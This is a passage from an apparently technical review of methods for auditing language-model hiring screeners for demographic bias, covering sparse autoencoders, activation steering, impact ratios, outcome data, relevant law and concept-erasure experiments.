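Probes, mean differences and mediation all require the auditor to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder requires less foresight. It is a small neural network that expands a model's activations into a much longer list of features, sets all but a few of them to zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. Training reduces the error

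‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²,

where **ĥ** is the rebuilt version. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to respond to something more specific than an ordinary neuron does.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In its deepest layers, their autoencoders turned 896 numbers into 4,480 features and kept the 50 most active. To label the features, they wrote 665 short prompts, such as "His wife", and tagged each with any of eleven concepts that applied, including marriage, class and female gender. They then calculated

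ΔP = P(feature active | concept present) − P(feature active | concept absent)

and kept features with a positive ΔP for at least one concept. Each feature's main label was the concept that it detected best, on a measure of precision where 1 is perfect. The average precision in each layer was only 0.22 to 0.27, although a few features exceeded 0.55. Many of the labels are therefore loose, and a feature that responded to something outside the eleven concepts could only receive the nearest available name.

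Autoencoders can also miss information that affects decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering to show that demographic information could change a model's credit decisions, but found no features for race using autoencoders at four layers. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it. An employer therefore can't infer from the absence of a "race feature" that a model is unbiased. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, linking a disparity in the model's output to particular features and then altering those features to test the link.

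### An audit of perceived expertise

Fuentes and Mueller make the most direct case for internal audits, because they measured both activations and behaviour in the same models. They had GPT-5 write 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, then added a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman", with or without the user's occupation. They gave these prompts to Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and recorded the expertise score at the end of each prompt. They measured behaviour by the reading level of each answer, averaging a formula based on word and sentence length with one based mainly on the share of unfamiliar words.

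They checked whether the expertise direction represents expertise. In nearly every occupation, the score was higher when the user's job matched the question than when the user worked in an unrelated field. Adults scored higher than children, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college, except in Gemma-2-2B. Steering towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and steering away made them easier. These checks are good evidence that the direction reflects something close to expertise when users ask work questions.

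The evidence that race and gender shift the score is much less clear, because the main text conflicts with the caption to the main plot, as already noted. The text describes higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users in Gemma-2-2B, and high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users in Gemma-2-9B. The appendix describes substantial differences between combinations of race and gender, with Black and Hispanic women scoring well above White men in Gemma-2-9B, and further differences within particular occupations. But these results do not settle the matter, because 20 occupations, several groups and three models allow so many comparisons that some differences will look large by chance.

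A paired analysis might resolve the contradiction. Every question appeared with every demographic line, so the researchers could remove the variation between questions by subtracting the scores within each question. Without such a result, the evidence is only suggestive. The differences in Gemma-2-9B also run against the usual stereotypes.

The clearest demographic difference was by income. In most occupations, the models wrote at a higher reading level for high-income users than for low-income users, which a test of outputs would have caught. One appendix caption reports a small but consistent difference in reading level in favour of Asian users, although the main text describes reading level as largely unresponsive to race. The researchers stopped the models after 100 tokens, so both measurements could have missed differences that would have appeared later in each answer.

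A shift in the score also may not always be a fault. Fuentes and Mueller consider race, gender and income irrelevant to expertise *when profession and education are constant*. Prompts without an occupation don't hold them constant, so a model might guess that a high-income user has more professional experience. Supporters of internal audits can reply that such guesses are statistical discrimination, which is what an employer should worry about. The prompts that state an occupation are still the fairer test. The main text reports that the differences shrank in those prompts, but the caption notes that adding an occupation often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

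### Steering the hiring decision

Fuentes and Mueller next tested whether the same direction affects hiring, using four versions of each of the 111 information-technology résumés. The table gives the share of all 444 versions that each model accepted.

| Model | Steering away from expertise | No steering | Steering towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
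| **Llama-3-8B** | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

A direction built from general statements about expertise could therefore change decisions about résumés. This is the study's best evidence that an internal audit can find something relevant to a screener. But Fuentes and Mueller used strong steering, with coefficients of 5 and either −5 or −10, which moved the activations by at least five times the average difference between expert and novice sentences.

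The names had no comparable effect, as the lack of significant differences between groups suggested. In Gemma-2-9B, the average expertise scores for the four combinations of race and gender ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3. The confidence intervals for the hiring rates treat the four groups as separate samples, even though each contains the same résumés, so a paired comparison could have detected smaller gaps. The hiring experiment shows that the models could act on a difference in perceived expertise, but it does not show that names produced such a difference.

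The reversed scores in Llama-3-8B raise doubts about what the direction represents. Steering towards expertise made this model slightly more likely to hire, yet rejected candidates had an average score of 0.17 and accepted ones 0.16. The reversal may be a fluke, because Llama rejected only 21 of the 444 versions. Five or six of these came from each group, so the rejections may have involved as few as six different résumés.

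Fuentes and Mueller's steering results give little support to their suggestion that Llama relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. Steering away from expertise reduced the hiring rate to 41.2%, compared with 85.4% for collaboration and 88.5% for adaptability. The comparison is rough, because the vectors may have different lengths. A simpler explanation is that steering along a direction can push a model towards Yes even if that direction is not what normally distinguishes the candidates it accepts. If so, a lower "expertise" score for one group of applicants would not necessarily mean that Llama rated them as less employable.

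### Choices that can change the result

An auditor who measures a direction has to choose a layer and a token, and these choices can change the result. Fuentes and Mueller used a middle layer of each model because earlier research had found abstract concepts there. They averaged over all the tokens in a sentence to build the direction, but measured the score at a single token. Other choices would also have been reasonable.

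They computed a second direction, specific to hiring, by comparing résumés that suited a job with résumés that didn't. They then selected the layer and token where adding the resulting vector most favoured Yes over No on 20 of the information-technology résumés. Adding this vector raised Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 2.7%. These shifts are less impressive than they look because the vector was selected for its effect on the answer. In the Gemma models, subtracting it had less effect than subtracting the general expertise direction. Anyone who searches many layers and tokens for a group difference should confirm the finding on résumés not used in the search.

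Fuentes and Mueller used a few fixed prompt templates, and people rarely end a question about their work with "For reference, I'm a woman". A shift that appears after this sentence may not appear when a model infers gender from a name or a membership listed on a résumé.

Hu and colleagues show how much a direction can depend on the texts used to train the probe. They trained one set of probes on hospital notes that stated a patient's race and another on notes that indicated it only indirectly, through language or country of origin. For White patients, the second set produced directions that the models associated with words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in those notes. An auditor who used such a direction to study how a model treats White job applicants would partly be measuring how it treats Russians.

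Hu and colleagues also found that the most active neurons are not always the most influential. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons linked to indirect signs of Asian identity were more active than neurons linked to explicit labels for it, but altering the explicit-label neurons changed the model's guesses about patients' race more. This may be because the task asked for a racial label. The study did not test whether either group of neurons affects diagnosis or treatment.

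Finally, the auditor names the direction, and readers can infer more from the name than the evidence supports. Fuentes and Mueller built directions for expertise and nine other qualities, including leadership, motivation and problem solving, and most of the ten were similar. A shift in "expertise" may therefore be a shift in some broader favourable impression. The direction for "experience" was an exception. In all three models, rejected candidates scored slightly higher on it than accepted ones, while in the two Gemma models they scored lower on expertise. An auditor of Gemma who had started with sentences about experience could have reached the opposite conclusion about which candidates the model rated highly, using the same résumés and decisions.

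## The case for judging a system by its outcomes for real applicants

Paired tests and internal audits both use inputs that an auditor has written or altered. People who favour outcome data argue that the employer should instead look at which real applicants get through the screener. Applicants care about whether they are selected, and since the 1970s US employment law has treated a large gap in selection rates as grounds for investigation, even if nobody intended it. In an outcome audit, the auditor also doesn't have to guess which cue or direction matters, because selection rates reflect everything the screener uses.

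### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group:

*r* = *s*(group) / *s*(top).

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. Auditors usually also check that the difference is too large to be chance. Bommasani and colleagues use the standard test for two proportions,

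*z* = [*s*(top) − *s*(group)] / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*(top) + 1/*n*(group))],

where *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined and each *n* is a number of applicants. A *z* of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose 600 White and 200 Black people apply through the employer's screener. The screener ignores names, but it answers Yes for 60% of applicants with an unbroken employment record and 20% of those with a career break, whatever their race.

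| | Selected, unbroken record | Selected, career break | Selected, all | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White applicants** | 270 of 450 | 30 of 150 | 300 of 600 | 50% |
| **Black applicants** | 48 of 80 | 24 of 120 | 72 of 200 | 36% |

The impact ratio is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72 and *z* is about 3.4, so the screener has an adverse impact on Black applicants, although a paired test would find no decision gap. The whole disparity comes from the preference for unbroken employment. Whether that preference is defensible depends on whether it helps identify good workers, which neither the ratio nor the paired test can show.

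The ratio can mislead when used alone. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.72, but *z* would be only 1.1 and the gap could easily be due to chance. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when a screener accepts most applicants. If a screener accepted 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio would be 0.82, although the second group's rejection rate would be ten times as high.

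### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million job applications from the vendor pymetrics. 3.4 million people submitted them between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the online-game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of people picked at random from its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treat the other applicants as rejected, since employers with thousands of applications per position were unlikely to consider them further.

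When the researchers pooled all the positions, they found no adverse impact. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio among these groups was 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier pooled analysis.

The results were different when each position was analyzed separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. After a correction for testing so many positions, 82 remained, or 10.6% of the 772. The corrected figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for White applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, nearly 40,000, went to positions with adverse impact against them. If these applications had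 been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 would have received a recommendation, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

Pooling the results probably hid the disparities here by averaging them with positions that had little or no gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) instead gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two gaps cancel out. That can happen, but few positions here had adverse impact against White applicants. A gap of 29 points in a quarter of applications averages out to about 7 points over all of them if the others have no gap. With a top rate of 58.3%, the gap must be nearly 12 points to breach the four-fifths rule. A vendor with enough unproblematic positions can therefore pass a pooled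 audit despite severe disparities in the others.

The study also shows why a check before deployment may not be enough. The vendor tried to remove adverse impact from every model before release, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that it did so during training for the seven models they inspected. Adverse impact still appeared among real applicants, possibly because the people who applied for a given job differed from those in the vendor's test data.

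The researchers go too far in the Stanford article when they write that these tools "increase racial bias". They had no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools, so the study can't show whether the models made hiring more or less equal.

Outcome data can also reveal a harm unrelated to group membership. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. They compare this result with the correspondence experiment at 108 large companies, where rejections were close to independent. But the fictitious applicants in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak applicant would tend to be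 rejected everywhere even if every employer used a different method. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the shared vendor caused the pattern. A shared vendor can still produce identical rejections in some cases, because 42 of the models served more than one company.

### What an outcome gap leaves unexplained

The main objection to outcome data is that they can show a gap without showing what caused it. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability and didn't know how well the game scores predicted performance at work, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. The same problem led economists to move from regressions to correspondence experiments. The researchers reply, correctly, that adverse impact is enough to begin an investigation under US law. But an employer that wants to fix the screener still has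 to find out what produced the gap.

The ratio also depends on who applies. If the employer advertises more widely and attracts many inexperienced Black applicants, the ratio may fall even though the screener hasn't changed. Earlier discrimination can also lower the ratio by weakening applicants' résumés, even if the screener itself doesn't discriminate.

Equal outcomes can hide discrimination too. Suppose 60% of the Black applicants for a job would pass the screener on their merits, compared with 50% of the White applicants. If the screener marks down Black-associated names enough to reduce the Black pass rate to 50%, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but one in ten Black applicants has lost an interview because of a name. A paired test would detect this easily.

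An outcome audit also requires data on which group each applicant belongs to. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported theirs. They expect they undercounted adverse impact as a result. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

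Finally, the employer gets this evidence late. In the worked example, the gap would become statistically significant only after about 260 people had applied, and by then about nine fewer Black applicants would have passed than if the selection rates had been equal. The employer can avoid some of this harm by running the screener on past applications before using it for decisions, much as Gaebler and colleagues did with teaching applicants in Texas. Past applications come from real people, but future applicants may differ from them, so the employer would still need to monitor results after release.

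### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 most directly requires outcome data. Automated hiring tools must undergo an independent bias audit based on impact ratios, but the law does not require paired tests or an examination of the model's activations. A vendor may give the auditor selection records from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge them. An auditor who merged the pymetrics data in this way would report the reassuring ratio of 0.90.

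Compliance is also hard to establish. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports. Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report has broken the law or is exempt.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties cover how companies build and control a system but don't prescribe an impact ratio, a paired test or an internal audit. A provider could use any of the three to manage risk. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills,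 2026). The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, and passed a narrower one on automated decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the new law focuses more on real-world outcomes than on the technology. But the law appears to be mainly about the process around a decision, since much of the argument over the draft rules concerns when a tool materially influences a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The focus on outcomes that PYMNTS describes therefore shouldn't be read as a requirement to calculate impact ratios.

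The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its early enforcement is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. The state attorney general has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticises this policy because it doesn't bind later decisions.

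California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses that law covers, so they are not primarily a test for bias. The state's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring tools, which took effect in October 2025, matter more for the employer's question. They make the quality and scope of an employer's anti-bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. They don't specify the kind of test, so an employer could offer a paired test, outcome data or an internal audit.

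US federal agencies are moving away from outcome data. The Supreme Court created disparate-impact liability in *Griggs* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. In April 2025, an executive order set out to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. The Office argued that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone and so press employers to make decisions based on race (summarised in National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

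This objection has some force, since an employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates could favour applicants by race to improve those rates. But an employer can often reduce a disparity without favouring anyone by race. In the worked example, it could drop its preference for unbroken employment across all applicants. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), defends the guidelines as a research-based framework for hiring on merit and warns against removing them without a replacement.

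The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department rescinded the federal contractor rules that contained the guidelines, effective 26 October 2026. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC's rescission was still under review in October.

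Employers still have reason to collect outcome data, because the June opinion does not have the force of law and applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal or state law. In June 2026 the government extended its approval of record-keeping under the guidelines until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. Disparate treatment is still banned, but no federal rule requires an employer to check for it with a paired test.

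*Mobley v. Workday* may show how courts apply these principles to AI screening. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination on all three grounds. Mobley says Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In 2024 the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

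Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated. A disparate-impact claim depends mainly on outcome data, although either side could use paired tests or examine the model to explain a disparity. If the case reaches that stage, the parties will probably argue about whether to pool applicants across Workday's customers, a choice that completely changed the result for pymetrics.

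## How an internal difference does or does not change a decision

An employer that finds a disparity, in a paired test or among real applicants, still has to find out what inside the model produces it. An employer that finds a worrying difference in an internal audit has to find out whether the difference affects anyone's application. Both need to know how a shift in the activations changes the screener's answer.

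### From activations to a score

Suppose an auditor runs two copies of a résumé through the screener and records the activations at one point in the model, **h**(W) for the White-named copy and **h**(B) for the Black-named one. Let S be the log odds of Yes over No, so that the screener answers Yes when S is above zero. If the two sets of activations are close enough, S changes almost in a straight line between them:

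S(B) − S(W) ≈ **g** · (**h**(B) − **h**(W)).

Here **g**, the gradient, lists how much S changes per unit of change in each activation. The auditor can split the difference between the copies along perpendicular directions, each a vector **u** of length 1, and add up the contributions:

S(B) − S(W) ≈ sum over all directions of [**u** · (**h**(B) − **h**(W))] × [**g** · **u**].

The first bracket is the *shift*, which is how far the name moves the activations along the direction. The second is the *sensitivity*, which is how much the score changes when the activations move one unit that way. An internal audit that compares expertise scores measures a single shift. A paired test of Yes or No answers shows only whether the whole sum changes the answer.

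In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a version of this rule for experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another. If the activations are split into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying everything.

The directions have to be perpendicular, or adding up their contributions counts some of the difference twice. This would happen with Fuentes and Mueller's ten directions, most of which were similar to each other. The activations also have to carry all of the name's influence on the answer. The last token's activations at the final layer do, because the model computes its answer from them alone. At a middle layer, other tokens' activations may also carry information about the name. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed two words in a film review, copying the early-layer activations for either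 word moved the model's answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

The straight-line approximation can also be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with exact measurements for individual connections inside a model and found weak agreement, with an R² of 0.27. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found it generally good for autoencoder features, though its estimates were sometimes too low. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. The formula explains how the two audits can disagree, but an auditor who wants the size of an effect should measure it directly.

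### Four ways the audits can disagree

Suppose the auditor measures only the expertise direction, but one other direction also affects the decision. The table gives four possible results for a pair of résumés.

| | Expertise: shift × sensitivity | Other direction: shift × sensitivity | Score, White-named copy | Score, Black-named copy | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sensitivity** | −0.4 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes, Yes |
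| **Cancelling shifts** | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes, Yes |
| **Threshold not crossed** | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Yes, Yes |
| **Unmeasured direction** | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | −0.2 × 1.0 = −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Yes, No |

In the first three rows, the internal audit finds the same shift of −0.4, but the paired test finds no change in the answer. In the last row, the internal audit finds no difference, but the applicant loses an interview.

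An auditor can look for the first case with causal mediation analysis. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, apply it to a model that makes predictions from tabular data. If copying a component's activations leaves the output unchanged, they conclude that the component is not on a causal path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction. This is slightly too strong, because a component containing two shifts that cancel each other would give the same result.

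Cancelling shifts worry supporters of internal audits most, because the shifts might not cancel on a new prompt. If the sensitivity to the other direction fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the Black-named copy's score would drop to 0, which is the threshold. But the difference between the first two rows depends partly on how the auditor chooses the directions. The two shifts in the second row, −0.4 and 0.2, are equivalent to a single shift of about 0.45 along a diagonal direction to which the score has zero sensitivity. The same activations can therefore be described as "two biases that cancel" or as "a difference with no effect". To justify calling them two biases, the auditor needs separate evidence that the two directions represent different things, or that the score's sensitivity to them changes independently from one prompt to another.

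Auditors can also create the appearance of cancellation by searching for it. In their film-review test, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a method to find one direction in the model's activations that would change the answer. Copying that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did, so the rest of the activations must have offset part of the effect. They show that this was largely because the training rewards bigger effects. When they trained the method to match the real effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. A powerful direction found by such a search is therefore weak evidence that a model has a hidden bias.

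The third case is the easiest to detect, because the auditor can record the score as well as the answer. In the example, the chance of a Yes falls from 82% to 79% if the model picks its answer at random according to the odds. If it always gives the more likely answer, a shift of −0.2 changes the decision only for applicants whose score would otherwise be between 0 and 0.2. If 3% of résumés are in that range, the decision gap is three percentage points. The gap could be much larger for an employer who accepts fewer people, if that puts more applicants near the threshold. With Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, compared with 40% to 83% once the prompt described a real company. The higher acceptance rates may be one reason the bias was harder to see with the simple prompts.

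To find the fourth case, the auditor has to measure more directions or start from the paired test and work backwards, because measuring expertise, however carefully, would not reveal it.

### Measuring along the decision itself

Without choosing a concept in advance, Wang and colleagues took pairs of candidates who were all White, male and non-disabled. They changed one label for the first candidate and recorded the resulting difference in the activations at the last token. They projected this difference onto the *decision axis*, the direction in which the final layer distinguishes an answer of "1" (hire the first candidate) from "2". A positive value means the label pushes the model towards the first candidate. They averaged the results over 1,770 pairs, ten for each occupation, and repeated the measurement at every layer.

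Alignment training barely changed the contributions of demographic labels in the early layers of Olmo-3-32B, but the changes diverged in the deeper layers. By the final layer, training had shifted the contribution of a female label by +0.267, a Black label by +0.440 and a disability label by −0.083.

These shifts in activations match the changes in the models' hiring choices. This agreement is nearly guaranteed at the final layer, because the model computes its score for each answer by rescaling and then projecting the same activations.

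An auditor can learn more from the earlier layers, since they suggest where the effect develops, but they are harder to interpret. A model may encode disability in an early layer along a direction unrelated to the final decision axis, in which case this method would record a value near zero. Averaging over the layers also changes the result. The average shift for disability was +0.049, lower than for gender (+0.094) or race (+0.184) but still positive. An auditor who reported only that figure would conclude that alignment had moved the model slightly towards hiring disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues also found the lowest average for disability in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, so disability's low ranking is more dependable than the sign of its shift.

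### What steering and erasure measure

Steering and erasure test different parts of the formula. Steering tests the sensitivity, using a shift whose size the researcher chooses. Fuentes and Mueller's large changes in hiring rates are therefore evidence about sensitivity, and do not show how far a name moves the activations.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a direction that works for steering a "control handle". Researchers can use it to change the model's behaviour, but the model may not use it to reach its ordinary decisions. The direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well. Strong steering may also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, and the later layers may then respond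 in ways they never would to a real résumé. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported.

Erasure gives both copies of the résumé the same value along a direction, which removes that direction's shift. If the gap in scores shrinks, the direction was contributing to it on ordinary inputs. In the table's third row, erasing the expertise direction would close the gap. In the first and last rows, it would change nothing. In the second row, it would create a gap of 0.2 in favour of the Black-named copy, because it would remove one of two effects that had cancelled out. An employer who erases a direction should therefore repeat the paired test afterwards.

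An erasure that works doesn't prove that the direction represents only race or gender. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may carry correlated or unrelated information, which erasure would also remove. When an erasure fails or only partly works, it may have missed information stored elsewhere. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives an example from a model that interprets images. Erasing a gender direction at one layer removed roughly 60% to 90% of the internal signal for occupations such as nurse and librarian. The model described nurses as female in 65% of images before the erasure and 30% after it. These figures are rough because there were only 20 images per occupation, but a partial effect would be expected if gender information is spread over several directions, tokens and layers.

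### Editing race and gender out of a screener

Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that changing a model's activations can reduce bias in hiring decisions. They applied affine concept editing, a form of erasure, to four open models. They learned the directions to edit from short artificial scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues wrote, then tested the edit on real résumés. The procedure has four steps at each layer.

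1. Average the activations over all tokens for each of two groups, such as scenarios about White people and scenarios about Black people. Call the averages **r**₊ and **r**₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that the most variable activations don't dominate. Rescale the result to length 1 to obtain the direction **u**.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction, *b* = ½(**r**₊ · **u** + **r**₋ · **u**).
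4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, replace its activations **v** with **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**, which moves them to the midpoint.

They calculated separate directions for race and gender and applied both corrections at every token and every layer.

Suppose the two groups average 40 and 44 along the race direction, so *b* is 42. The edit moves a résumé at 45 to 42, a change of 3. A simpler method would set the value to zero, a change of 45, even though zero is not neutral for this model. In preliminary tests, setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this may be because activations in Gemma-3 are unusually large.

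With the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically under one percentage point and always below 2.5, compared with up to 11 points with anti-bias instructions alone. This is strong evidence that the directions, or something closely tied to them, caused most of the bias.

In one test, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership of an alumni technology network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers had learned the directions from names and other explicit signals. They present this as their strongest evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. However, names and colleges may also share associations with social class, and the edit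 could have removed some of those. Either way, the result is encouraging for employers, because the edit reduced a gap that deleting names from résumés would not have removed.

The edit had side effects. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the change in the share of all candidates they accepted.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in acceptance, simple prompt | Change in acceptance, realistic prompt |
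|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 79.9% | 79.8% | −1.4 points | −6.8 points |
| **Gemma-2 27B** | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
| **Gemma-3 27B** | 77.3% | 76.2% | +1.8 points | +3.6 points |
| **Gemma-3 12B** | 73.2% | 69.5% | −0.7 points | +13.5 points |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under the realistic prompt mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. Raising White candidates to the Black candidates' acceptance rate would increase the model's overall rate by only half the racial gap, or about six points at most, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. An employer would have to check separately whether the edited model still picks suitable candidates, because MMLU doesn't test this.

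Erasing one demographic attribute can also leave others mostly unaffected. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether chatbots tailor their recommendations to the user's apparent race, gender or age. In Mistral, removing the gender direction lowered the measure of gender-related recommendations by 0.169 and changed the measure for race by only 0.004. In Qwen3-8B, erasure was up to 9.2 times as effective as telling the model to ignore demographics.

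### Race directions that did not transfer

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) obtained weaker results with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They wrote short profiles of university and job applicants, used names to signal race, and asked the models to accept or reject each applicant. Gemma admitted 62% of university applicants with White-signaling names and 50% of those with Black-signaling names. Telling Gemma not to discriminate made its bias worse in both tasks.

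To find where Gemma represents race, the researchers searched its 2,048-dimensional activations for a set of 500 directions. They wanted directions along which copying the activations from one applicant to another would make the model answer as if the second applicant had the first one's name. At the best layer, copying had this effect in 85% of test cases for admissions and 84% for hiring. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this kind of search can exaggerate a direction's effect, so these figures alone don't show how much the model relies on those directions.

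Nguyen and Tan then replaced every applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races. To measure bias, they gave each profile four names, one for each of four racial groups. They scored each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions. The bias score is 100 times the average standard deviation across profiles, so it is 0 if the name never changes a decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

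| Gemma's task | Source of the race directions | Bias score before | Bias score after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Admissions** | Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| **Hiring** | Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 64% | 67% |
| **Hiring** | Admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| **Admissions, profile as a list** | Admissions | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
| **Admissions, race stated** | Admissions | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

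In the first two rows, the edit reduced the bias score by 57% and 38%. The hiring result also shows that individuals can be treated unequally even when group averages are equal. After the edit, acceptance rates for the four groups were all between 66% and 67.5%, but a bias score of 5.3 means that the answer still depended on the name for roughly one profile in nine. The name helped a given group in some profiles and hurt it in others, so these effects largely cancelled out in the averages.

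The directions for admissions worked well for hiring, but not when the researchers put the same admissions profile into a bulleted list. With the list, the bias score fell mainly because Gemma rejected almost everyone. A model that rejects every applicant gets a perfect score of 0, so the score can't be interpreted without the acceptance rate. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit reduced bias, but averaging all the activations at that layer worked about as well, so the result is poor evidence that the 500 directions specifically represented race.

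Deleting the race subspace was less reliable than averaging. The deletion cut the bias score to 2.6 in admissions, but it made Gemma reject everyone in hiring. Deleting 500 random directions had the same effect in both tasks, so the failure in hiring was probably due to damage to the model more than anything about race. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

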